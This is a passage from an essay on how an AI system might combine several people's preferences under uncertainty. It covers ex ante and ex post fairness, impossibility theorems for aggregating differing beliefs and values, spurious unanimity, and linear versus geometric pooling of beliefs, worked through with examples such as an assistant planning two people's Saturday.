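An ex ante egalitarian prefers e′, because it gives A and B equal prospects. An ex post egalitarian prefers e, because the gap between A and B will be smaller however the coin lands. The total is 4 either way, so efficiency favors neither option.

Adler and Sanchirico favour the ex post view and want policymakers to focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". The difference matters most for dangers such as pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which pose a small risk to everyone but severely harm a few people when they occur. Before a disaster, everyone's prospects may be equal, so there is no inequality to correct under the ex ante method. The ex post method includes the inequality that the disaster would cause, so using it typically leads to more resources for prevention. Mongin and Pivato report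 that applied work is divided between the two methods.

### Counting both

Gajdos and Maurin (2004) give weight to both kinds of equality. A simple case of their approach uses the Gini rule, which for two people multiplies the lower utility by three quarters and the higher by one quarter, then adds the results. You can apply this rule to expected utilities, or apply it to each outcome and then take the expected value. The compromise is a weighted average of these two scores. Gajdos and Maurin's own version replaces both the Gini rule and the expected value with broader classes of rules.

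With equal weights, e and e′ tie under the compromise, each averaging 1.5. Both methods give e a score of 1.5, while e′ gets 2 for equal prospects and 1 for unequal results. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides between them.

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) had earlier proposed a different compromise, called min-of-means. Their rule takes several ways of distributing a total weight of 1 over every combination of a person and a state of the world. It computes an option's weighted average under each of them and keeps the lowest. Mongin and Pivato illustrate it with four sets of weights, which I use in the last row below. The other rows show how the rules score Diamond's two policies and two options with equal results:

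| Rule | A gets 1 (u) | Coin decides who gets 1 (f) | Each gets 0.5 | Coin decides whether both get 1 or both get 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic, c = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fleurbaey's rule, with square roots | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gini compromise, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Min-of-means | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The quadratic rule ranks f above u, but level with the options that guarantee equal results. Only the two compromises rank equal results first, the fair toss second and favouritism last.

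Marc Fleurbaey (2010) objected that a weighted average can have the drawbacks of both methods, and the Gini compromise does. It violates statewise dominance by ranking f above u. It also violates the ex ante Pareto principle by ranking m′ above m, by about 39.6 to 36, although both people expect more from m.

Fleurbaey's rule keeps statewise dominance. For each outcome, it finds the equally distributed equivalent, which is the utility level that would be just as good for the group if everyone had it. It then takes the expected value of these levels. If the group judges settled outcomes by the sum of square roots, (1, 0) is as good as (0.25, 0.25), so its equivalent is 0.25. Both u and f always lead to an outcome of this kind, so both score 0.25. (Mongin and Pivato list a sure 0.5 for each person above the shared gamble under this rule, but by its formula the two tie.)

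The rule also respects unanimity when the options involve no risk for anyone, and when everyone faces the same risk and will end up at the same level. In the second case, people who agree beforehand won't have opposed interests afterwards. Fleurbaey proved that only rules based on equally distributed equivalents satisfy both of these requirements and statewise dominance. The geometric mean already has this form, but the raw product doesn't, which is why the product could make the AI gamble when everyone preferred a guaranteed 6.

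In the Saturday plan, the square-root version of Fleurbaey's rule scores the concert at 2.5 and dinner at 4, so the assistant books dinner even though Maya and Tom each have a higher expected utility from the concert. The rule therefore gives up the ex ante Pareto principle when people's outcomes diverge. It also gives Diamond's B no credit for the equal chance it offers. An AI designer who agrees with Diamond or insists on following every unanimous preference can't adopt this rule.

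### A coin that keeps the peace

A coin toss can also keep people cooperating who would otherwise fight. In the discussion under Mennen's essay, one agent wanted to fill the universe with paperclips and the other with staples, and both preferred a fair toss to a fight. An AI that maximizes the sum with equal weights may toss the coin, but its objective doesn't require it to. With unequal weights, it gives the universe to the agent with the larger weight.

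The commenter who raised the case wanted to require that nobody be worse off in expectation with the AI than without it. Another commenter objected that this would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave, since freeing the slave would make the kidnapper worse off. The first commenter replied that the kidnapper's loss may not matter if CEV is an act of altruism, but that if CEV is a bargain, the AI must not harm anyone with the power to stop the project.

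One commenter credited Yudkowsky with the idea of letting a coin decide what the AI maximizes. Tossing the coin before building the AI avoids Machina's problem, because an AI built to make paperclips has no reason to toss it again.

Another commenter suggested that the AI could leave some people worse off as long as nobody could predict who they would be. The commenter who had raised the paperclips case answered that this would have to be unpredictable even to people who knew every detail of how the AI worked. Otherwise, people would do best to study its design and try to shut it down if they found they would lose. A coin toss can meet this standard, but it is much less clear that an AI's uncertainty about people's values can.

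### Does ignorance give anyone a fair chance?

The assistant assigns Maya and Tom each a 50% chance of being the one who enjoys the concert. These probabilities reflect its ignorance rather than a coin toss, and what Maya and Tom would want on reflection may already be fixed. The work on Diamond's example doesn't settle whether this kind of ignorance gives anyone a fair chance, so the analysis here is my own extension of it.

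Maya and Tom each get an expected utility of 5 from the concert, and the same from a coin toss between the concert and the hike. The ex ante method, like any rule that uses only expected utilities, must therefore treat the two plans as equally fair.

A coin toss can be fair even after its result is fixed. If the assistant tosses a coin, covers it with a cup and lets Tom call it, the procedure is fair even though the coin has already landed. So the difference between a coin toss and uncertainty about people's values can't be that the values are already fixed.

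Who could know the result matters more. Nobody can see the covered coin, but Tom may know that he was only being polite about music. In that case the concert gives him no chance of a good Saturday, whatever probability the assistant assigns. Even if he doesn't know now, he could think about it and object once he found out. If Tom's reflection could go either way, and nobody could predict which, the case would be closer to a coin toss. Yudkowsky's notion of spread covers both cases, so we can't tell from its size whether anyone has a fair chance.

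A coin toss also gives Maya and Tom equal prospects under every value hypothesis, so their prospects stay equal even if the assistant's probabilities are wrong. Suppose it should have been 60% sure that they were being polite. The concert would then have an expected value of 6 for Maya and 4 for Tom, but the coin toss would still be worth 5 to each. And if an assistant's ignorance counted as fairness, it could make its plans look fairer by not asking people what they want.

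*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* argues that the complaint about leaving someone badly off does not apply to hypothetical agents who each represent one measure of an algorithm's quality. Value hypotheses have no claims on the assistant either, so giving two of them equal probabilities does not by itself treat Maya and Tom fairly.

An AI can count real lotteries as fair chances without counting its own ignorance. For each value hypothesis, it works out each person's expected utility over the coin toss, combines these across people, and only then averages over the hypotheses. To ignore the value of the toss as well, it must combine people separately for each pair of a hypothesis and a coin result. With the minimum as the combining rule, the scores are:

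| What counts as a chance | Concert | Coin toss between concert and hike | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of values and the coin | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Only the coin | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 4 |

I think the middle row fits Diamond's reasoning best. It ranks the toss above dinner because Maya and Tom would have equal chances whichever hypothesis is true. It ranks the concert last because under either hypothesis one of them would have no chance.

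This position has the drawback of violating both principles that the pure methods preserve. If the hike is unavailable and no coin toss is possible, the assistant books dinner even though the concert gives both people higher expected utility, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle. The position also violates statewise dominance, since it ranks the toss above dinner even though each possible result of the toss scores 0. When a toss is available, though, Maya and Tom lose nothing in expectation if the assistant tosses a coin instead of booking the concert. Someone who agrees with Adler and Sanchirico would still choose dinner, because the toss will leave one of them with a Saturday worth 0.

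## Why differing beliefs and differing values cannot be combined together

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, and it fails when people use different ones. When two people differ in both beliefs and values, no group ranking can follow expected utility and also respect every preference they share.

### Savage's framework

The probabilities in a lottery are given, but in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from a person's preferences. His framework has states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and consequences, which are what people care about. An option assigns a consequence to each state, such as the concert if it rains and the hike if it doesn't. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among all such options satisfy seven axioms, she ranks the options by expected utility. Her preferences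 determine the probabilities uniquely, though her utilities still have an arbitrary zero and unit.

Suppose Maya wants a concert ticket, and is indifferent between winning one if it rains and winning one if a card drawn from a pack numbered 1 to 100 shows 70 or less. We can infer that her probability of rain is 0.7 only if the ticket is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Savage's axioms guarantee this through state-independence, the property that a person ranks consequences the same way whichever state is true.

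The axioms don't determine what anyone should believe, so Maya and Tom can both satisfy all seven even if she thinks rain is likely and he doesn't.

### Two impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that turn individual beliefs and values into group ones. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on individual beliefs, and its values only on individual values. If everyone shares a belief, the group must share it too. The group must also never choose an option when everyone, judging by their own beliefs and values, prefers another. They proved that the only procedures for beliefs that meet these requirements are dictatorial, meaning that the group always adopts the beliefs of one particular person.

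Letting the group's beliefs depend partly on people's values does not solve the problem. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, showed this by dropping the assumption that the group handles beliefs and values separately. He also considered one set of individual preferences at a time, whereas Hylland and Zeckhauser used a version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which links the group's choices across different sets. Mongin's premises are Harsanyi's, with Savage's axioms in place of the vNM conditions.

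The result depends on which Pareto condition the group must satisfy. If the group only has to follow preferences that everyone holds strictly, one person can dictate both its beliefs and its values. Strict Pareto rules out even a dictator. If the dictator is indifferent between two options and the other person prefers the first, strict Pareto requires the group to prefer the first, but a group that copies the dictator would be indifferent.

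### Fitting four terms into two

In the two-person proof, let pA(s) and pB(s) be the probabilities that A and B assign to state s, and let uA and uB be their utilities for consequences. The group has its own probabilities q(s) and utilities G. Since the zero point of each utility scale is arbitrary, we can choose one consequence and set its utility to 0 for A, B and the group.

As in Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of A's and B's. Savage's framework has no ready-made lotteries to mix, so Mongin needed a new argument for this step. He used an axiom that lets you divide any event into ever smaller ones. Let a and b be the weights. For an option that yields x in state 1 and y in state 2,

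q(1)G(x) + q(2)G(y) = a pA(1)uA(x) + a pA(2)uA(y) + b pB(1)uB(x) + b pB(2)uB(y)

The left side has two terms and the right side has four, yet they must be equal for every choice of x and y. If y is the consequence worth 0, this leaves

q(1)G(x) = a pA(1)uA(x) + b pB(1)uB(x)

The formula also covers an option that yields x in both states. Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so

G(x) = a uA(x) + b uB(x)

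Multiplying this by q(1) and subtracting the line before it gives

a[q(1) − pA(1)]uA(x) + b[q(1) − pB(1)]uB(x) = 0, for every x

There are three ways to satisfy this equation:

- *Shared probabilities.* Both brackets are zero, so A, B and the group all have the same probabilities. This is Harsanyi's case.
- *Shared utilities.* If uA and uB are the same, the equation only requires q(1) to be a weighted average of pA(1) and pB(1). This is linear pooling.
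- *A dictator.* If a is zero, the group adopts B's probabilities and B's utilities, and if b is zero, it adopts A's.

The algebra also allows some odd solutions when A and B want exactly opposite things. We can exclude these by assuming that A and B rank at least one pair of consequences in the same order.

Suppose A and B have equal weights, and A gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 while B gives it 0.4. Adding their expected utilities then counts A's utility 1.5 times as much as B's in state 1, and B's 1.5 times as much as A's in state 2. When a consequence is certain, the sum counts both utilities equally. The group therefore ranks consequences one way when they are certain and other ways when they depend on the state, which violates state-independence.

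There are exceptions with three or more people. Suppose Maya's probability for state 1 is 0.7, Tom's is 0.6, and Priya's is 0.3, and Priya's utility is again the sum of Maya's and Tom's. If their weights are 1, 2 and 1, the terms add up to Maya's utility plus 1.5 times Tom's in either state, so the group can treat the two states as equally likely and satisfy every premise. But the weights have to fit the beliefs. Equal weights would work only if Maya and Tom had the same probability for state 1. Mongin shows that such exceptions require some people's utilities or probabilities to be combinations of other people's.

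### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin and Pivato trace the impossibility to cases like the one below, in which option g competes with an alternative that gives everyone 0.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| B's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| A's utility from g | 20 | −10 | 8 |
| B's utility from g | −10 | 20 | 8 |

Both prefer g, but A is counting on state 1 and B on state 2. They disagree about which state is more likely and about which state makes g a good choice, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin called this spurious unanimity.

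Still, an AI that adds utilities has no reason to object to this particular g, since the total is 10 in either state. Suppose the loss is 25 instead of 10:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility by own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility from g | 20 | −25 | 2 |
| B's utility from g | −25 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | |

Each person still expects to gain, so the ex ante Pareto principle, applied with people's own probabilities, requires the group to choose g. But the total is −5 in every state, so the expected total is −5 under any probabilities, and the AI doesn't have to determine whether A or B is right about the odds. Critch and Russell's cake example has the same structure, because the bet on the cake's colour lowers Alice and Bob's total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour is.

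With these beliefs, both people accept g if the loss is below 30, even though the total is negative once the loss exceeds 20. They can unanimously choose more harm when they disagree more. For example, if each were 90% sure of their favoured state, they would both accept any loss below 180.

Small disagreements about probabilities are enough to cause the problem. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives a general method for constructing examples with two people who rank some pair of consequences in opposite orders. The method uses an event that the first person thinks is more likely than not and the second thinks is less likely than not. One option produces the first person's favourite consequence if the event happens and the second person's favourite if it doesn't. The other option does the reverse. Both people prefer the first option because each thinks it is more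 likely to produce their favourite. Under Savage's axioms, such an event exists whenever the two people's probabilities differ at all.

For example, suppose Maya gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Tom gives it 0.8, so both expect rain. Now add a card draw that both agree is independent of the weather and has a 60% chance of success. Maya gives rain and a successful draw together a probability of 0.54, and Tom gives them 0.48. Suppose also that she wants the concert and he wants the hike. Both then prefer a plan that chooses the concert if it rains and the draw succeeds, and the hike otherwise, over the opposite plan, because each thinks the first plan is more likely than not to give them what they want.

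Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Everyone wants the bridge, but for different reasons. One group in the poor country expects it to bring in so many people and products that a way of life they think backward will disappear. The other group expects only a little extra trade, which will make life more convenient without threatening traditions they love. Mongin argues that an international organization offering to build the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to do so. In his view, a preference isn't a reason by itself, so the organization must look at people's reasons, and these conflict. He thinks unanimity doesn't settle whether to build the bridge, but he doesn't conclude that the organization should refuse.

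Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. The cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, and the sentimentalists do the reverse. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin says their agreement is again spurious. I find this much less convincing than the earlier version, where at least one group will be surprised by the result. Here both groups know what they will get and want it, all things considered.

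That difference supports a narrower objection to the ex ante Pareto principle. Mongin writes in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that although people may have the final word on values, nobody has it on facts, which evidence can settle. On this view, the AI should respect unanimity about consequences but form its own view of the probabilities. Mongin gives this solution qualified support, admitting that judgements about consequences also depend on facts. For example, a large fortune is worth less to someone who knows he will die tomorrow. Idealization reduces this problem because idealized preferences already take the relevant facts into account.

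The solution also requires more information. Mongin imagines an insurer who asks experts to rank possible policies but doesn't know how to find out the experts' probabilities. An AI that learns only from people's choices is in a similar position, because a choice reflects both beliefs and values, and the AI has to separate them to combine values alone. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep a limited form of ex ante unanimity, which applies only when people agree on the relevant probabilities.

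### Weakening the theory of rational choice

Diamond kept the ex ante Pareto principle and gave up expected utility for the group. The corresponding response here is to drop Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires a comparison of two options to depend only on the states where their consequences differ. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if individuals drop the principle too, because statewise dominance is enough to produce it.

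The table with the loss of 25 shows the problem for a rule that adds the two people's values, since g has a lower total than nothing in both states. Other rules also conflict with what both people want if they treat A and B alike and follow unanimous preferences about settled outcomes. Suppose the rule ranks (20, −25) below (0, 0). Because it treats A and B alike, it must also rank (−25, 20) below (0, 0), so dominance makes the group reject g, which both people want. Now suppose the rule doesn't rank (20, −25) below (0, 0). It must then rank (25, −20) above (0, 0), since both people do better at (25, −20) than at (20, −25). An option that gives A −20 and B 25 in state 1, and the reverse in state 2, is then better than nothing in both states. Dominance makes the group prefer this option to nothing, though A and B each expect −2 from it. Taking the minimum leads to the first conflict, and taking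 the maximum leads to the second. Neither argument depends on the group's probabilities or its attitude to risk.

State-independence is a more promising assumption to drop, since it is often false. For example, money is worth less to most people if they are dead. Mongin and Pivato add that someone who cares about how income is distributed might stop caring if climate change had nearly destroyed life on Earth.

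Without state-independence, the group can add up people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. The sum always respects unanimity. It may count A's utility more than B's in state 1 and less in state 2, but this is now acceptable because the group may value consequences differently in different states.

But this leaves the group without definite beliefs. If the weights are equal, the sum counts a consequence in state 1 as 0.6 times A's utility plus 0.4 times B's. The group might think state 1 has a 50% chance and value the consequence at 1.2 times A's utility plus 0.8 times B's, or it might think state 1 has a 90% chance and use smaller utilities. Only the product of probability and utility affects its choices, as in Fallenstein and Stiennon's account of loudness. Mongin concludes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". If an AI used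 this sum as its objective, nobody could tell from its choices whether its beliefs fit the evidence.

You could try to restore state-independence by including the state in each consequence, so that "rich on a ruined planet" and "rich on a healthy planet" become separate consequences. Mongin and Pivato say this doesn't help here, because the theorems require a wide range of options. Savage's framework would include an impossible option that yields "rich on a healthy planet" in the state where the planet is ruined.

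Mongin also tries an intermediate approach, due to Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind. It allows utilities to vary with the state but infers people's probabilities from how they would rank options if the probabilities were fixed at specified values. If the group must respect unanimity in these hypothetical rankings too, each person has the same weight in every state, and part of the impossibility returns. Under strict Pareto, everyone must then agree on the relative probabilities of the states in any set where people's utilities are different enough.

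This result is weaker than the original, because people's utilities may not differ enough in every state. Mongin gives the example of two holidaymakers who want different activities in good weather but don't care what they do in bad weather. He also doubts that people can always make sense of questions about what they would prefer if they had somebody else's probabilities.

### When the state is what someone would value

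Hylland, Zeckhauser and Mongin were not writing about uncertainty over people's own idealized values, so the application here is mine. What Maya would value on reflection is itself a state, and it changes her utilities, since the concert is her best option under one hypothesis and her worst under the other. State-independence therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't apply unaltered. An AI can add up Maya's and Tom's expected utilities, using each person's own probabilities for the value hypotheses, without contradicting itself, because it need not rank the concert and the hike in the same order under both hypotheses.

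Spurious unanimity can still occur. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 60% chance that they were both being polite, Tom thinks there is a 60% chance that they both meant it, and dinner is worth 5.5 to each of them instead of 4.

| | They were being polite | They meant it | Expected utility by own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's utility from the concert | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Tom's utility from the concert | 0 | 10 | 6 |
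| Total from the concert | 10 | 10 | |
| Total from dinner | 11 | 11 | 5.5 each |

Both prefer the concert, but dinner has the higher total under either hypothesis. Choosing the concert would in effect give Maya 1.5 times Tom's weight if they were being polite, and Tom 1.5 times Maya's weight if they meant it.

An assistant with no common scale across hypotheses can do this, since nothing fixes what equal weight would mean from one hypothesis to the next. But an assistant that has such a scale and gives Maya and Tom equal weight under every hypothesis can't, because it faces the problem of fitting four terms into two separately under each hypothesis. Suppose it can adapt its plans to what it learns about their values, and Maya and Tom want different things under every hypothesis. Then it can respect all their unanimous preferences about such plans only if they have the same probabilities.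 So the normalization that makes the two Mayas comparable also brings back most of the impossibility.

The original theorem still applies in full to disagreements about ordinary facts. Settling the value hypothesis fixes Maya's and Tom's utilities, but they may continue to disagree about the weather.

### People with sets of beliefs

The trouble may be that Savage requires exact probabilities. Someone might think only that the chance of state 1 is between 45% and 70%. In a model named after Truman Bewley, a person has a set of probability distributions and considers one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. If neither option is at least as good as the other in this sense, the person is undecided.

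Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon worked out in 2016 what the Pareto principle requires of a group of such people. Nakamura (2026) explains in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that the group must still rank consequences by a weighted sum of utilities. Every distribution in the group's set must also belong to the set of each person with a positive weight. If no distribution is plausible to everyone, somebody's weight must be zero. This result assumes that, for each person, there are two consequences between which only that person has a preference.

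Suppose A's range for the chance of state 1 is 45% to 70%, and B's is 30% to 55%. With the loss of 25, A no longer endorses g, because its expected utility for A is −4.75 if the chance of state 1 is 45%. B is undecided for the same reason, so the spurious agreement disappears. More generally, if each person endorses an option under every distribution they find plausible, both endorse it under any distribution they share, so a group that uses a shared distribution will agree with them. If the ranges were instead 58% to 70% and 30% to 42%, both would endorse g and the conflict would return.

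This is encouraging for an AI that serves idealized people, whose views about facts should overlap. But the result depends on treating every distribution in a person's set alike. Nakamura studies people who find some distributions more plausible than others. In his model, a person gives each distribution an allowance, zero for the most plausible ones and larger for the less plausible. The person considers one option at least as good as another if, under every distribution, its expected utility falls short of the other's by no more than that distribution's allowance.

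Nakamura proves that the group can give everyone a positive weight only if there is a distribution that everyone finds *most* plausible. If A's best guess is 51% and B's is 49%, somebody must get zero weight, even if each takes the other's guess almost as seriously as their own. This is because when little is at stake, any shortfall under the less plausible distributions is within the allowance made for them, so people decide by their best guesses alone. A small enough bet can then produce the same spurious unanimity that arises when people have exact probabilities.

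Unusually, the model doesn't require these preferences to be transitive, so someone may find x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, without finding x at least as good as z. Nakamura grants that letting a group rank options this way is controversial. His result is therefore less of a problem for someone who insists on transitive group preferences and is content to treat all plausible distributions alike.

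Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find a conflict even when everyone has the same set of beliefs. They consider the principle that if nobody is willing to say that x is at least as good as y, the group shouldn't say so either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, worth 0 to each of them, with a reform. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state, and the payoffs are swapped in the other. Both think the chance of the first state is anywhere from 20% to 80%.

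Ann, who puts the probability at 80%, and Bob, who puts it at 20%, each expect 10 from the reform, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. The principle therefore forbids the group from saying so. But the reform's total is −40 in both states, so a group that adds their utilities with equal weights must prefer the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, given the same diversity of utilities, the principle lets the group give positive weight to more than one person only if those people share a single, exact probability distribution; otherwise, only one person's values count.

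This principle is easier to give up than the ordinary Pareto principle. Neither Ann nor Bob favours the reform, and each is undecided only because they can't rule out probabilities that would make the reform good for them. Kurata and Nakamura themselves later restrict the principle to options over which people's values don't conflict.

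## Rules that combine beliefs and values by limiting the Pareto principle

Spurious unanimity depends on disagreement about probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, therefore apply the Pareto principle only to options whose outcomes everyone assigns the same probabilities. A group can satisfy this weaker principle and still rank options by expected utility. Later writers also limit the principle, but they disagree about how far to limit it and whether the same theorem should determine the group's beliefs.

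### Unanimity about agreed odds

Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each gets a utility of 1 from winning, 0 from calling it off and −5 from dying, and each is 85% sure that he will win. The duel's expected utility for each is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight, but their agreement is spurious. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society can't use this agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

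Their restricted condition covers two options only if everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. If everyone is then indifferent between the options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group which maximizes expected utility meets this condition if and only if its utilities G and its probabilities q are both weighted sums:

G(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + a constant

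q(E) = b₁p₁(E) + … + bₙpₙ(E), where the b's add up to 1

The first formula is Harsanyi's theorem again, because agreed probabilities turn options into ordinary lotteries. The second is more surprising, because the condition applies only to events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, yet it determines how the group must treat events whose probabilities they dispute.

To see why, suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if it doesn't, and getting them the other way round. The group must also be indifferent, so it gives the event one half too. Now suppose person A gives events E and F a probability of 0.3 each and person B gives them 0.8 each, but the group gives E a higher probability than F. Because events can be divided as finely as we like, there is another event whose probability, for each person and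 for the group, is halfway between the probabilities of E and of not-F. A gives it (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5 and B gives it (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, but the group gives it more than 0.5, which we have just ruled out. So the group's probability for an event can depend only on the list of people's probabilities for it, and a similar argument shows that the dependence is linear.

With equal weights, the duel has a total utility of −4 whoever wins, so the group opposes it. The weights on people's utilities can differ from the weights on their beliefs, so a group can count everyone's wishes equally and still trust some people's judgement of the facts more than others'. But without further conditions, some weights may be negative.

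Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a condition that respects more agreements. Like Mongin, they hold that beliefs can be mistaken in a way that tastes can't. So they count a unanimous preference if some shared belief would justify it for everyone, even if nobody holds that belief. Suppose again that Maya is 60% sure they were both being polite and Tom is 60% sure they both meant it. If dinner is worth 5.5 to each of them, no shared probability makes the concert better than dinner for both, so their agreement doesn't count. If dinner is worth 4, as in the original plan, any shared probability between 40% and 60% makes the concert better for both, so their agreement counts.

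### Choosing the weights

Gilboa and colleagues allow a new choice of weights for every new set of preferences. With at least as many people as outcomes, some choice of weights will usually produce any group utility function you like, so their formula may rule out very little. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, looks for one rule that covers every possible set of preferences, and derives it from six axioms. Two of them do most of the work:

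- *Restricted monotonicity.* Suppose the group is indifferent between two options, and one member doesn't care about anything. If she comes to prefer the first option, and her probabilities for the outcomes of both options match the group's, the group must now prefer the first option too.
- *Independence of redundant acts.* Suppose everyone finds each option outside some set exactly as good as an option inside it. The group's ranking within the set must then not depend on what people think of the options outside.

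Under the other four conditions, the group is indifferent if everyone is, nobody can impose their beliefs on the group, small changes in people's preferences don't cause jumps in the group's preferences, and it doesn't matter who holds which preferences. Leaving aside cases where people's utilities are all identical or exactly opposed, only one rule satisfies all six conditions. It averages people's beliefs, applies range normalization to their utilities, and adds the results.

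Yves Sprumont characterized an alternative rule that also adds normalized utilities but computes each person's expected utility with that person's own beliefs. In an example from Brandl on which the two rules differ, option f yields outcome a in state 1 and b in state 2, and option g yields c in both states.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
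|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Person 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sprumont's rule chooses f, by 1.8 to 1.7. Brandl's rule gives each state a probability of one half and chooses g, by 1.7 to 1.

Brandl's rule, like any that uses range normalization, depends on which outcomes count as possible, and he accepts that fixed weights lose their appeal when that set changes. The rule also averages only the beliefs of people who care about the outcome, because the preferences of someone who is indifferent to everything reveal no beliefs. If Maya and Tom plan their Saturday this way, the rule ignores the beliefs of a meteorologist who doesn't care what they do, even about the chance of rain. An AI can ask the meteorologist, but the axioms don't supply a method for using the answer.

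### Agreement that rests on different information

People can also give the same probability to an event for incompatible reasons. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) gives an example in which Alice and Bob will share the winnings from a bet on a card drawn from a pack with a single joker. They can bet that the card is the joker or that it is an ordinary card. At first they agree that the probability is 0.49 for a red card, 0.49 for a black card and 0.02 for the joker. Then Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red.

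| | Red | Joker | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at first | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Alice, after her news | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob, after his news | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average after the news | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Both are now 96% sure that the card is ordinary, so they agree on all the probabilities that matter to the two bets. The restricted condition therefore requires the group to bet on an ordinary card. But the card is neither black nor red, so it must be the joker. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance.

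A defender of averaging could say that it applies only to beliefs people hold before they receive private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that this distinction is partly a matter of convention, since the beliefs people start with come from earlier evidence. The group could average the original beliefs and then update on what Alice and Bob have learned, but the updating alone would solve the problem. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, add that anyone who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition can see which events they give zero probability, and so already has the missing information.

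Brandl replies that the problem disappears if people are able and willing to share what they know, as Alice and Bob would be. He also notes that not every disagreement comes from private information, and that the disagreement in the duel plausibly doesn't. His reply is fairly strong for idealized people, who would know what the AI knows. But an AI working with actual people's reports can't assume that they have talked to each other.

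The problem can arise even when people aren't certain of their beliefs and keep no secrets. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) describes a group that unanimously wants Britain to stay in the European Union because everyone expects Brexit to harm the economy. Some members believe the government's advisers predicted harm and are right. The others believe the advisers denied it and are wrong. They agree about the harm only because two disagreements cancel out, one about what the advisers said and one about how reliable the advisers are.

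### Pooling beliefs so that the group can learn

Dietrich keeps the weighted sum of utilities but replaces linear pooling of beliefs with geometric pooling:

q(s) = k × p₁(s)^b₁ × … × pₙ(s)^bₙ

The weights b are at least 0 and add up to 1, and k rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the card example, Alice gives black a probability of 0 and Bob gives red a probability of 0, so the group rules out both and is certain of the joker.

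Dietrich's main argument is about how a group's beliefs should change with new evidence. He adapts the duel to have three states. The first man would win in state 1, where he is stronger. The second man would win in state 2, where he is stronger, and in state 3, where he has a better weapon. The first man still fears death, but the second cares only about winning. Both then learn that they are not in state 3.

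| | Utility if 1 wins | Utility if 2 wins | Old probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 | Old value of duel | New probabilities of states 1, 2 | New value of duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0 | 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group, linear pooling | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28 | −0.19 |
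| Group, geometric pooling | 0.5 | −2 | 0.51, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.01 |

Calling off the duel is worth 0. A group with the linear probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 should respond to the news by dividing the first two by their sum, 0.6, which gives 0.83 and 0.17. The duel's value should then rise to about 0.08, and the group should come to favour it. But if the group instead averages the men's updated beliefs, the duel is worth −0.19 and the group still opposes it. The geometric group values the duel at 0.01 whether it updates before or after combining the men's beliefs.

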